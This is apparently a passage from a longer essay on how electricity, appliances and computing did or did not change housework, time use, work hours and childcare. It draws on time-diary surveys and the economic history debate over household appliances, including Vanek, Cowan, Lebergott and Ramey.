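# Which parts of human life resisted transformation by past general-purpose technologies

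## How to tell whether a part of life has changed

Electricity, computing and the internet are the usual examples of general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Over roughly 140 years they changed what people in rich countries do for a living, how factories run and how news travels. Some parts of life seem to have changed much less. Researchers who argue this usually point to housework, the care of children and old people, the length of the working week, the school classroom, commuting to an office, sleep, and personal relationships. Others reply that several of these changed a great deal and only appear stable because researchers measured the wrong thing. The two sides disagree partly about the facts, but a good part of their disagreement is about what counts as a change and how to measure it.

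### Three technologies and their dates

The definition of a general-purpose technology goes back to the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. As Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) summarize it in *General Purpose Technologies*, such a technology spreads to most sectors, gets better and therefore cheaper for its users over time, and makes it easier to invent and produce new things. They add that most technologies do all of this to some extent, so general-purpose technologies differ from others in degree. Electricity spread more evenly across industries than computing did, but computing improved far faster. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960.

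Electricity reached American homes in towns first and farms late. Nearly 70 percent of households had a connection by 1929, and the census counted electric lighting in 79 percent of homes in 1940 and 94 percent in 1950. Affordable personal computers arrived in the 1980s. Census Bureau surveys found a computer in about 8 percent of households in 1984 and 62 percent in 2003, and an internet connection in 18 percent in 1997 and 55 percent in 2003. Jovanovic and Rousseau were puzzled that home computers spread no faster than electricity had, given how quickly computer prices fell. Their best guess was that people had to learn to use them.

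### Four things "changed little" can mean

Someone who calls an activity unchanged may mean that people spend as many hours on it as before, that they do it with the same tools and motions, or that the amount and quality of the result are the same. They may also mean that the institution is the same, including who does the activity, where they do it, under what rules, and who pays for it. One of these can change completely while the others stay the same.

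The time people spend on an activity can stay the same while the activity changes in other ways, as happened with keeping in touch. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly table *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, people aged 15 or over spent an average of 0.19 hours a day, about eleven minutes, on personal phone calls, mail and e-mail in 2003. The figure for 2025 was the same, but the way people keep in touch had changed greatly. The iPhone was still four years away in 2003, whereas the definitions in the Bureau's *American Time Use Survey* (2026) include texting and internet video calls in this category. The result changed too, since a grandparent can now see a grandchild as well as hear her. So did the institution, as shared household lines gave way to personal phones.

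On an average day in 2003, 26 percent of people made a call or dealt with messages as their main activity, for about 44 minutes each. By 2025 the share had fallen to 19 percent, but those people spent about an hour each, so the average across everyone stayed at about eleven minutes. These figures count only main activities, so a text that somebody sends while cooking counts as cooking.

A change may also come late. The first large central power station opened in New York in 1882, but American productivity growth fell as electricity arrived in the 1890s and picked up only after 1915. Textile mills at first replaced the steam engine with one electric motor and kept the old shafts to drive the looms. A visitor to such a mill in 1905 could have accurately reported that electricity had changed almost nothing about how people worked there. Productivity rose once central power grids and separate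 motors for individual machines had spread. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first use to ordinary use, includes this slow reorganisation as well as the purchase of the equipment.

No statistic can show whether an activity will never change or just hasn't changed yet, but it helps to know how long the activity has been exposed to a technology. Electric light and motors have had about three generations to change daily life, and the home internet has had about one. Work done at home shows the danger of judging too early. In 2003, 19 percent of employed people did some work at home on a day they worked, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time-Use Survey* (2004). In 2025, the share was 35 percent.

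### How time diaries work

Of the four meanings, hours are by far the easiest to measure, and the best instrument is the time diary, in which a person lists every activity of one day in order and how long each lasted. Many European surveys hand out a paper diary with ten-minute slots. In the American survey, an interviewer phones one person per household and asks about the day before, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., including where the person was and with whom. If two activities overlapped, the respondent says which was the main one. Coders then assign each activity to a category, of which there were 438 in 2003.

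Half of the diaries cover a Saturday or Sunday, so that there are enough weekend days to study, and the statisticians weight these days back down to two sevenths of the week. Because the published averages include pensioners and schoolchildren as well as full-time employees, and Sundays as well as Tuesdays, a figure like "3.03 hours of work a day" does not describe a typical working day.

The alternative is to ask people how many hours a week they spend on something. This is cheaper, but the question is hard to answer. As Robinson, Martin and colleagues (2011) explain in *The overestimated workweek revisited*, respondents have to decide what counts, recall every episode in a week and add up the lengths, all in a few seconds. When researchers ask for estimates of nearly everything a person does, the answers add up to considerably more than the 168 hours in a week, because people count overlapping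 activities twice and round up the time they spend on things that make them look good. Diaries avoid this problem because each day's entries must total 24 hours.

The error can be large for housework. In a survey from around 2000 that collected both estimates and diaries from the same people, men estimated 23 hours a week across nine household tasks and recorded 10 in their diaries. Women estimated 32 and recorded 17. Counting chores done alongside something else narrowed the gap by only two or three hours. Asking about "yesterday" rather than "last week" did not narrow it at all, even though yesterday was the diary day. So forgetting is not the main problem, and people seem to answer with a general impression of how much they do.

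For paid work, recall does much better. Robinson and colleagues thought that workers overstate their hours by 5 to 10 percent, but Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, showed that the main table behind this could not be right. If *H* is the average for all workers, *H*ₘ for men and *H*𝓌 for women, then the share of men in the sample has to be

*p* = (*H* − *H*𝓌) / (*H*ₘ − *H*𝓌).

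One set of published averages was 43.5 hours for everyone, 46.7 for men and 43.9 for women, which is impossible because the overall average must fall between the other two. When Frazis and Stewart redid the comparison, the hours people reported actually working in a given week were within 0.2 hours of the diaries on average. Their answers about "usual" hours were still two to four hours too high. Frazis and Stewart work for the agency that runs both surveys, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

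Diaries also contain errors, because people forget what they did or fill a gap with what they normally do. Harms, Gershuny and colleagues (2019), in *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study*, tested diaries' accuracy by having volunteers in Oxfordshire keep a paper diary while wearing a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. Across 131 people, the average time in eight of ten groups of activities differed by less than 10 percent between diary and camera. Eating had the largest difference, mostly because the people coding the pictures split a breakfast into eating, talking and reading the newspaper, while the diarist just wrote "breakfast". The match was looser for individuals than for averages, and 72 percent of the volunteers had been to university, so the test supports using diaries mainly for group averages.

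Better methods cannot fill two gaps in the diary record. The first national diary study in the United States dates from 1965, when nearly every home already had electricity, so long-run estimates of housework have to rely on older, patchier studies. The yearly American survey began in 2003, when more than half of households were already online, so comparisons that start there can show the effects of smartphones and streaming but not of the computer's arrival.

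### The American day in 2003 and 2025

The table gives hours per day for people aged 15 and over, and each main category includes related travel. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculated the 2003 figures in 2009 to make them easier to compare with later years.

| Activity | 2003 | 2025 | Change in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care, including sleep | 9.34 | 9.80 | +28 |
| – sleep | 8.57 | 9.03 | +28 |
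| Eating and drinking | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Household activities | 1.83 | 1.99 | +10 |
| – cleaning, laundry and other housework | 0.61 | 0.56 | −3 |
| – cooking and clearing up | 0.53 | 0.71 | +11 |
| Shopping and services | 0.81 | 0.69 | −7 |
| Care and help within the household | 0.56 | 0.49 | −4 |
| Care and help for other households | 0.28 | 0.15 | −8 |
| Paid work and related activities | 3.69 | 3.32 | −22 |
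| Education | 0.47 | 0.44 | −2 |
| Organisations, civic life and religion | 0.32 | 0.28 | −2 |
| Leisure and sports | 5.11 | 5.16 | +3 |
| – socialising | 0.78 | 0.58 | −12 |
| – watching television | 2.58 | 2.61 | +2 |
| Phone calls, mail and e-mail | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Other | 0.19 | 0.27 | +5 |

Over 22 years, sleep gained the most time in the average American day and paid work lost the most. Time spent cooking rose by a third, face-to-face socialising fell by a quarter, and help for people in other households fell by nearly half. Time spent on eating, television and leisure as a whole hardly changed. The gains across all the main categories add up to about 45 minutes, so about 3 percent of the day moved from some activities to others.

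That number is very small, but it is a net figure for a whole population, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. Men's time spent cooking and clearing up rose from 0.26 to 0.51 hours a day, while women's rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Leisure time stayed level partly because screen time replaced time spent socializing. Between 2015 and 2025 alone, time spent on games and leisure computing rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day.

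An average can also change when no individual's habits do. Average paid work fell by 22 minutes, but employed people worked about as long on the days they worked, 7.6 hours in 2003 and 7.66 in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *American Time Use Survey*, front page). The share of people working on any given day fell from 44 percent to 40. An ageing population probably explains much of that drop, since Americans aged 65 to 74 average about an hour of work a day and those aged 35 to 44 average nearly five.

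The two samples also differ in size and in the dates they cover. About 21,000 people gave diaries in 2003, none of them for Thanksgiving or Christmas Day. About 6,100 did in 2025, when a government shutdown left a gap in the data from 30 September to 11 November. Because of these differences, a change of two or three minutes is too small to count as evidence.

### Rich countries and poor countries

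Twenty-two years is a short time in the life of a technology. Another approach is to compare countries at one time, on the reasoning that a rich country has far more machinery per person than a poor one. Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) did this for all of humanity, including children, in *The global human day*. They combined time-use surveys from 58 countries with employment statistics from 139, mostly for 2000 to 2019, and sorted activities by their purpose. For instance, cooking at home and cooking in a restaurant both count as food preparation, and a bus driver's shift and the passengers' rides both count as human transport.

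Time spent growing and collecting food varies most with national income, from more than an hour per person per day in the poorest countries to less than five minutes in the richest. This difference frees about 1.2 hours a day, roughly the amount that richer populations add in leisure, company and meals (about 1.5 hours). Richer populations also spend about 0.4 hours more on trade, finance, law, government and shopping, which Fajzel and colleagues group together as "allocation".

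Four activities show no detectable trend with income: food preparation (0.9 hours a day), moving people about (0.9), hygiene and grooming (1.1) and meals (1.6). Together they take 4.5 hours, or 30 percent of waking life. In the American diaries, eating and drinking took 1.21 hours and grooming 0.67 hours in both 2003 and 2025. Cooking time rose between those years, while travel time, summed from separate entries in the table, fell from about 1.24 hours to about 0.99.

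A flat trend across countries does not guarantee a flat trend over time, because countries differ in much besides technology and the margins of error are wide enough to hide a modest slope. The figure for transport, for example, is 0.9 hours, plus or minus 0.2. Broad categories can also hide change. If cooking moves from homes into restaurants and factories, the institution changes greatly, but much of the time can still count as food preparation, so the total barely changes.

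The comparison's one great merit is that it covers all 24 hours. Housework, the classroom, commuting and the rest became standard examples because they appeared to have resisted change, so they cannot show how common such resistance is. The list would look the same whether nine tenths of life had stayed the same or only one tenth. Such cases can show how stability comes about where it does occur. To find out how often it occurs, researchers would need a list of activities drawn up before anyone looked at the trends, and that list would have to include growing food.

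## Housework after electric appliances

Only 24 percent of American houses had running water in 1890, and the average household carried 9,000 gallons of water and seven tons of coal around the home every year (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, *Engines of Liberation*, 2005). In 1912 Thomas Edison told *Good Housekeeping* that electricity would turn the housewife into a "domestic engineer" and free a large part of her energy for other things. In 1920 the *Ladies' Home Journal* told readers that appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week (Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner, *The Household Equipment Revolution*, 2024).

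Electricity, running water and the main appliances spread through American homes mostly between 1900 and 1950. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether these technologies saved the hours of housework that were promised. The dispute is partly about what counts as housework and partly the result of a single misread table.

### Vanek and Cowan

The sociologist Joann Vanek started the dispute with a 1974 article in *Scientific American*. She had analysed a dozen studies in which home economists asked housewives, mostly on farms, to record everything they did for a week. The Purnell Act of 1925 had funded the studies, and more than 3,000 women took part. The economist Valerie Ramey reread most of these studies for *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (2008). She found that, excluding two small outliers, their averages ranged from 47 to 56.5 hours of housework a week,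 with a mean of 51.9. Housewives in the national diary study of 1965 averaged 51.8.

Vanek also noticed that women with electricity, plumbing and appliances spent as long on housework as women without them. At least five of the original research teams had noticed the same thing.

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered an explanation in her 1983 book *More Work for Mother*: machines took over the heavy work, and housewives used them to do more housework with less help. A housewife in 1950 could produce alone the middle-class cleanliness and health that had required a staff of three or four in 1850. In "Less Work For Mother?", an article in *Invention & Technology*, Cowan estimated that the average housewife worked 50 to 60 hours a week in both the 1910s and 1980. Her figure is too high for 1980, since the diary surveys of 1975 and 1985 both give about 43 hours, but it holds up for the decades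 when the machines arrived.

### Lebergott's table

Many economists believed that time spent on housework had fallen, and most of them relied on the economic historian Stanley Lebergott. In a 1984 book, excerpted in the blog post *Quotation of the Day* (DBx 2022), Lebergott wrote that the time housewives spent cooking and cleaning had fallen from six hours a day to one and a half. In an earlier book, he wrote that housework had fallen by about 42 hours a week between 1900 and 1966.

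Ramey checked Lebergott's sources. One was a 1917 dissertation by John Leeds, who surveyed 60 Pennsylvania families between 1912 and 1914. Leeds found that the housewives did 56 hours of housework a week (p. 68), and that everyone who did housework in those homes, including servants and relatives, did 102 hours in total (p. 67). Lebergott used the 102-hour total. His other source was the writer Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who had not done a survey and whose numbers were assumptions in a hypothetical example.

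Most economists who later wrote about the subject quoted Lebergott, so the error spread. Leeds's correct figure also has problems, because the housewives he studied estimated their hours from memory and had more children than average. But diaries from the 1920s show totals close to 56 hours, not 102.

### Ramey's estimates

Ramey wanted figures for the whole population, but the early diarists were mostly white farm wives. Starting from tables by Maud Wilson, a home economist in Oregon, she used data on 442 women to estimate how housework varied with family and schooling. A woman with some high school and no children did about 44 hours a week. Each child added nearly two hours, plus another 17 if the youngest was under one or another seven if the youngest was between one and five. Women who had never been to high school did six hours more. By this formula, a mother of two with some high school,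 whose younger child was three, did about 55 hours.

Electricity and plumbing made no measurable difference, although the margin of error could hide a saving of about three hours.

Ramey applied the formula to census data on families and schooling. It gives 58 hours for married women without a job in 1900 and 52.5 in 1960. These figures are projections that assume only family make-up and education mattered and appliances had no effect. Some checks support this assumption. The formula gives 56.7 hours for 1910, against Leeds's 56, and its figure for 1960 is within an hour of the national diaries of 1965. Ramey also fitted a formula to the 1965 diaries and used it to estimate earlier hours. It predicts 51.8 hours for Wilson's women in the 1920s, who actually did 52.7.

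For everyone else she relied on smaller studies, and the figures for men before 1920 are simply the 1920s figures carried back. Her estimates, in hours of housework a week, are these:

| Year | Married women without a job, 18–64 | All women, 18–64 | All men, 18–64 | Whole population, per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 58.0 | 46.8 | 3.9 | 16.4 |
| 1910 | 56.7 | 45.6 | 4.0 | 16.4 |
| 1920 | 55.6 | 44.5 | 3.9 | 16.3 |
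| 1940 | 52.5 | 41.9 | 7.7 | 18.5 |
| 1965 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 11.2 | 18.4 |
| 1975 | 43.5 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| 1985 | 42.4 | 28.4 | 13.9 | 17.0 |
| 2005 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

Women's housework fell by almost 18 hours a week over the century, and men's rose by 13. Half of the women's decline came in the ten years after 1965, when washing machines and vacuum cleaners were already old technology. Hours per household fell by 38 percent, but the number of people per household fell by 44 percent, so hours per person rose slightly.

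Housework per head rose because children became a smaller share of the population. Children did about four hours of housework a week in both 1900 and 2005, but their share of the population fell from 40 percent to 25 percent. If America in 1900 had had the age mix of 2005, Ramey's figures for each age group would average 19.3 hours per head, so the 18.5 hours of 2005 would be a small decline.

To test her 1900 figures, she raised her estimates for unmarried women and doubled the housework hours of employed men. These changes add only 2.6 hours to the 1900 average for adults under 65. The average would then have fallen from about 27 hours in 1900 to 23 in 2005, a real decline but much smaller than the one Lebergott estimated.

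### Cooking and cleaning, or everything

The best evidence against Vanek's claim comes from the diaries she wrote about. She had only the published tables, but many of the original diaries turned up in the US National Archives. In *Housework now takes much less time* (2016), Gershuny and Harms compared these with modern diaries. They found that rural women now spend much less time on housework than in the 1920s, and they regard Vanek's claim as refuted.

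Gershuny and Harms also object to comparing housewives from different periods. In the 1920s the great majority of married women were housewives. Later, women with less to do at home were the most likely to take jobs, so those who remained housewives were the ones with small children and a lot of housework. The average for housewives can therefore stay level even if women in every situation do less housework than similar women did before.

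This objection is good against Vanek but weaker against Ramey, who adjusted for the number and ages of children and also estimated hours for all women, with and without jobs. Her estimate for all women still falls by only six hours between 1900 and 1965. It falls by another 12 after 1965, so she agrees with Gershuny and Harms that women's housework declined over the whole period.

In Ramey's breakdown of housewives' weekly hours, the total stays level up to 1965 while the time for cooking and clothes falls:

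| Task | Farm, 1920s | Town, 1920s | National, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Care of clothing, including sewing | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, management, travel, other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

The farm wives in this table spent 284 minutes a day on food and cleaning, while housewives nationally spent 223 minutes in 1965. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that time spent on cooking and cleaning was already falling before its sharp drop after 1965. Total housework time stayed level because people spent more time on care and shopping.

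The sociologist Allison Daminger concluded in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that the answer depends on how housework is defined. Ramey uses a 1934 definition by the economist Margaret Reid, under which home production is any unpaid activity for the household that people could pay someone else to do. Shopping and childcare both count under this definition. The economist John Owen thought that family care, travel and home management should not count, because they are only partly work. Ramey replies that women did not see it that way. In the 1920s, 55 percent of farm wives said they enjoyed cooking most and only 13 percent said childcare, and Americans still rated cooking above childcare in 1985. A shift from cooking to childcare and errands was therefore not obviously a shift towards leisure.

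The narrow definition of housework is a fairer test of whether electric appliances save time, because the broad one includes tasks that appliances couldn't shorten, such as trips to the doctor. The broad definition matters more when asking whether technology gave households more free time.

### Why cheaper machines need not save time

The economic historian Joel Mokyr called the failure of housework hours to fall the "Cowan Paradox". Ramey says this is not a paradox in economic theory. In her model, a household divides its time between paid work, housework and leisure. It spends its wages on appliances and on market goods, such as restaurant meals. It combines appliances with housework to produce home goods, such as clean shirts.

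Let *N*ₘ be paid hours, *N*ₕ hours of housework, *w* the hourly wage, *K* the quantity of appliances and *q* the cost of having one unit of them. The household maximises

μ ln(market goods) + ν ln(home goods) + (1 − μ − ν) ln(leisure),

where μ and ν measure how much it cares about each kind of goods. Because of the logarithms, the household always divides its resources in the same proportions. It spends μ/ν times as much on market goods as on home goods, if an hour of housework counts as costing the wage it could have earned. Call this ratio *a*. Home goods cost *qK* + *wN*ₕ, so spending on market goods is *a*(*qK* + *wN*ₕ). Wages have to cover the market goods and the appliances:

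*wN*ₘ = *a*(*qK* + *wN*ₕ) + *qK*.

Now divide both sides by *wN*ₕ and write *s* for *qK*/*wN*ₕ, the cost of appliances relative to the value of the time spent on housework. This gives

*N*ₘ/*N*ₕ = *a* + (1 + *a*)*s*.

Appliance prices affect the balance between paid work and housework only through *s*. When the price halves, each machine costs less but the household buys more of them, so *s* can rise or fall depending on the elasticity of substitution between appliances and time, ε, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In Ramey's model, halving the price multiplies the quantity of appliances per hour of housework by 2^ε, so *s* changes by a factor of 2^(ε − 1).

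Take a couple who do 60 hours of paid work and 40 hours of housework a week. They care equally about market and home goods, so *a* = 1, and their appliances cost a quarter of the value of their home time, so *s* = 0.25. The ratio of paid work to housework is 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. Then the price of appliances halves:

| Elasticity | New *s* | Paid hours ÷ housework hours | Paid hours | Housework hours |
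|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |

With an elasticity of 2, machines mostly replace time. The couple buy four times as much equipment per hour of housework and work more outside the home to pay for it. With an elasticity of 0.5, machines are mostly useful in combination with time, as when someone still has to sort, load and fold the laundry that a machine washes. The couple spend less on appliances than before, so they need less money and do more housework. With an elasticity of 1, their hours do not change, but with twice the equipment they produce about 15 percent more home goods in the same 40 hours.

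A model that allows all three outcomes is hard to refute, so the size of the elasticity matters most. Between 1900 and 2005, wages rose about sixtyfold relative to appliance prices. Ramey compares that rise with the growth of appliances per hour of housework and gets an elasticity of about 0.8, which would move the ratio in the example only from 1.5 to 1.44. She calls the estimate merely suggestive, because both series rose for a century and might have done so for unrelated reasons.

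The result also depends on how people choose between home and market goods. Larry Jones and two colleagues, whose work Ramey discusses, built a version of the model in which better home technology raises paid hours only if the two kinds of goods complement each other. If people substitute one for the other, better home technology keeps them at home.

### Where the saved time went

In the model, households may take the gain from a machine as more output. This is easiest to see in laundry. In 1945–46 a US rural electrification agency timed farm wives doing the wash with and without electrical equipment. Without it, one of them, a Mrs Verett, took four hours to wash a 38-pound load and four and a half hours to iron it. With a water heater and an electric washer, dryer and iron, she took 41 minutes to do the washing and an hour and three quarters to do the ironing. The equipment saved her about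 six hours a load, even though she had already been using a petrol-driven washing machine.

Yet Invention & Technology gives the average time spent on laundry as 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. People washed far more. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to be washed. Housewives began to change both sheets every week, instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one. Teenagers started changing their underwear daily. Cowan thought that a housewife in the 1980s washed about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. Based on Mrs Verett's times, a housewife who still ironed everything could do only about three and a half times as much laundry in the same hours, so a tenfold rise also required no-iron fabrics, which arrived in the early 1960s.

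Historians call this rising standards, meaning that people use the time a machine saves to produce more or better of the same thing. This explains laundry well. The drop in "care of clothing" in Ramey's breakdown does not contradict it, because that category includes sewing and mending, which probably account for most of the drop.

**Servants.** Cowan's other explanation is that the machines replaced paid workers. In 1900 there were about 99 servants for every thousand American households, and by 1920 there were 58. Laundresses and commercial laundries lost their customers to the home washing machine. One wife told the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd in the 1920s, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid." Ramey estimates that servants' work, averaged over all households, fell from eight hours a week per household in 1900 to one hour by 1950.

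Losing seven hours of hired help could offset much of the time the machines saved. But housework hours were just as steady on farms, where 90 percent of the homes in the Department of Agriculture's diaries had no hired help to lose. Farm wives averaged about 52 hours a week in the 1920s, 52.1 in 1936 and 52.8 in a small Wisconsin study of 1953, even as electricity reached the farms.

The other problem is that servants mostly did extra housework rather than taking over the housewife's. In the same diaries, the city wives were graduates of elite colleges, and three quarters had hired help. Their households did about 20 hours more housework a week than rural ones, but the wives themselves did only two to five hours less than farm wives. A family that lost its maid could therefore let some of the extra work go. City homes also differed from farms in other ways, so the 20 hours is only a rough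 measure of what a maid added.

**Deliveries.** Households also lost the help of workers who lived elsewhere. Before families had cars, the grocer, the milkman, the iceman and the doctor came to the door. Once housewives could drive, the deliveries and house calls stopped, and housewives made the trips themselves. This explanation closely fits the rise in time spent on shopping, management and travel, from about four hours a week to ten. It is also the only one in which a new technology clearly added to housework.

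Mokyr (2000), in *Why "More Work for Mother?"*, argues that women did more housework because they had learned that it kept their families alive. In the last two decades of the nineteenth century, researchers identified a new disease-causing organism about every two years, according to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, *The Housework Monster*. Tuberculosis had seemed hereditary until its bacterium was discovered in 1882. Reformers now blamed children's deaths on poor mothering, and the new subject of home economics taught women to fight microbes with soap.

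Mokyr's account covers 1870 to 1945 and is persuasive for the early part of that period, but it does not easily explain differences between homes. If machines saved time and higher standards of hygiene used it up, then in any given year women who had heard the same advice but had no machines should have worked longer hours than women who had them. The diaries of the 1920s show no such difference. Nor does a 1943 study of Mississippi, where white and black homemakers both averaged around 53 hours a week, although most black families had no water supply in the house.

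Mokyr could answer that poorer women had not yet adopted the new standards, or could not afford to. That is probably true, and it brings his account close to Ramey's model, in which women with and without machines worked similar hours, but those with machines had cleaner homes.

Cooking for two takes more than half as long as cooking for four, so a country that splits into smaller households does more housework per person. In the early 1930s, single women with jobs did about seven hours of housework a week, because over 90 percent of them lived with relatives or as lodgers and somebody else cooked. By 1965 they did 17 hours, an increase that appliances did not cause but that kept average housework time up.

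In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, Bowden and Offer (1994) argue that appliances did not shorten the hours spent on housework in the United States and Britain until television took up a large part of people's time at home. They suggest that housework fell only once people had something better to do. The American timing fits this only loosely, since most homes had a television by 1960 and the sharp fall in housework came after 1965.

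Between 1965 and 1975, the time housewives spent on housework fell by about seven hours a week, even after Ramey allowed for smaller families and more schooling. Clothing care fell by three hours, and cooking and washing up by two. Nobody has a settled explanation for the decline. Ramey wonders whether TV dinners, dishwashers and polyester did more to reduce housework than washing machines and vacuum cleaners had, and she also mentions the contraceptive pill and the women's movement as possible causes.

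### Homes with and without machines

All these arguments share a weakness, because most of the researchers had no record of who owned which machine and used the passage of time as a proxy. *Appliances and their impact* (Bittman, Rice and Wajcman, 2004) instead used a 1997 Australian survey that combined time diaries with a list of each household's appliances. Women who owned more domestic technology rarely did less housework, and in some cases did more.

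Gershuny (2004) replied in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* that the earlier researchers had mistaken differences between households for changes over time. People in bigger homes have more to clean and buy more machines. A family with four children owns a dryer because it has so much washing, so comparing it with a single person who has no dryer doesn't show how the dryer affected the family's housework.

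Gershuny is right about this, and the same criticism applies to the evidence from the 1920s. Ramey's formula allowed for children and schooling but not for house size or family income. Homes with electricity may well have been larger, which could hide a real saving in time. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same households before and after they bought a machine, or find places that got electricity for reasons unrelated to how people lived. The test of Mrs Verett's laundry did compare before and after, but it measured only the time per load, not the number of loads.

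### Did appliances send women out to work?

Greenwood and colleagues make the most ambitious claim for appliances, that they were "engines of liberation" which freed married women to take paid jobs. In their model, households can buy new equipment that reduces the hours of housework. Rich families buy early and others wait for the price to fall. The full model produces a rise of 51 percentage points in the share of women in paid work. The historical fall in appliance prices accounts for 28 of those points, while the narrowing pay gap between men and women produces only 10 by itself.

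Part of the result follows from the model's assumptions. In the main version, equipment and housework combine in fixed proportions, and a woman takes either a full-time job or none. A family that buys the machines must therefore spend fewer hours on housework and cannot choose to wash more sheets instead. Greenwood and colleagues also ran a version without these restrictions, and appliances still accounted for slightly more than half of the observed rise.

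The bigger problem with "Engines of Liberation" is the evidence for the decline it tries to explain. It uses Lebergott's estimate that housework fell from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975. Ramey showed in 2008 what was wrong with his estimates, but Adamopoulou and colleagues repeated both figures in 2024. Using time diaries, Ramey estimates that women's weekly housework fell by six hours between 1900 and 1965 while men's rose by seven, so the total barely changed during the years when appliances spread fastest. She concludes that the data do not fit the claim that appliances freed women from housework.

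That conclusion is a little hasty, because a woman's chance of taking a job depends on her own housework rather than the household total. If her husband does more of the housework, she is freer to take a job even if the total stays the same. But his extra housework would then need an explanation, and appliances are not an obvious reason for him to take on tasks such as cooking.

Adamopoulou and colleagues support the thesis with evidence from other countries. Women's employment has risen in many places as appliances spread, and households in poorer countries, which own fewer appliances, spend more time cooking and cleaning. In 2005, 36 percent of households in Brazil, 64 percent in Mexico and 82 percent in the United States had a washing machine. Richer countries also have more schooling, smaller families and more office jobs, so this is weak evidence for the effect of washing machines themselves.

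Ngai, Olivetti and Petrongolo (2024), in *Gendered Change*, locate the main changes outside the home. They also find that American women's home production stayed near 40 hours a week until 1960, then fell to about 15 hours by the end of their series. That is half of Ramey's figure for 2005, but the gap probably reflects differences in classification more than real change. In their model, services that people buy improve faster than services they produce at home, so families replace their own work with paid work, much of it done by women. This shift and the decline of farming and manufacturing together account for about a quarter of the rise in women's paid hours between 1950 and 2019.

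Women's move into paid work explains only a small part of the fall in their housework in the decade after 1965. Housework fell by 11 hours among women without jobs and by three among women with jobs. If the share of women in work had stayed at its 1965 level, average housework would still have fallen by seven or eight hours, instead of nine.

Cowan's view lies somewhere between. She thought that women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances let them do so without ruining their health. She gave as much credit to vaccines and antibiotics, since a mother who might have to nurse a child through months of pneumonia could hardly hold a full-time job. Married women with jobs did about 25 hours of housework a week in a Rhode Island study of 1935, 29 hours in the national diaries of 1965 and 27 in 2005. The Rhode Island study covered only 69 women, but it provides no evidence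 that working wives spent longer on housework before the automatic washing machine than they did decades later.

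## Care of children and old people

By 1965, care was already taking up some of the time that housewives no longer spent on cooking and clothes. American parents later spent several more hours a week on child care, and most of that increase came over about ten years from the mid-1990s, when computers and the internet were entering their homes. Japan tried to have machines do some of the work of caring for old people. Its government began subsidising the development of nursing robots in 2013, and researchers still disagree about how well the robots worked.

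### Parents' hours

Ramey and Ramey (2010), in *The Rug Rat Race*, joined up 13 national diary surveys from 1965 to 2008. They counted physical care, play, homework, reading and talking to children, and driving them around. Their estimates imply these weekly hours for parents aged 25 to 34:

| Year | Mothers without a degree | Mothers with a degree | Fathers without a degree | Fathers with a degree |
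|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 13.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 1975 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 1985 | 11.3 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1995 | 13.4 | 14.2 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| 2000 | 15.6 | 20.5 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| 2008 | 15.9 | 20.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

Mothers with a degree spent about five hours a week more on childcare in 2008 than in 1965, and mothers without one spent just under three hours more, though the 1965 figure for graduates has a wide margin of error. Measured from 1975, the increases are larger, at about nine and four hours, because 1975 was close to the low point.

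In *Parental Education and Parental Time with Children*, Guryan, Hurst and Kearney (2008) found that mothers with a degree spent about 4.5 hours a week more on childcare than mothers with a high-school education or less, even though an hour with a child costs a well-paid parent more in lost earnings. The difference exists among mothers both with and without jobs. In data from 14 countries, they found that better-educated parents spent more time with their children both within countries and across them. They point out that leisure and housework do not usually follow this pattern.

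Between 1985 and 2008, mothers with a degree lost about ten hours a week of free time, which Ramey and Ramey define to include sleep. That loss covers the whole increase in the time they spent on childcare. They also spent less time on chores, but the hours saved roughly match the hours they added in paid work, so the extra childcare time did not come directly from appliances such as the washing machine.

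The newest diaries give little evidence of whether the gap between graduates and others has lasted. On an average day in 2025, 25 percent of women looked after someone in their household, for 2.5 hours, and 19 percent of men did so, for 1.9 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026). These figures include care of sick spouses and do not separate parents by education. The slight fall since 2003 in average time spent on household care may only mean that fewer adults live with small children.

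### Why childcare time rose

The rise in recorded childcare may reflect only a change in what parents wrote in their diaries. A father who irons while his son does homework can record either activity. In the discussion printed with the paper, the economists Susan Collins and Steven Landefeld both suspected that parents had become more eager to record the childcare. Six of the surveys between 1965 and 2000 shared a principal investigator and used very similar codes, and they already show most of the rise. A change in coding is therefore unlikely to explain it, but a change in how parents described their day still could.

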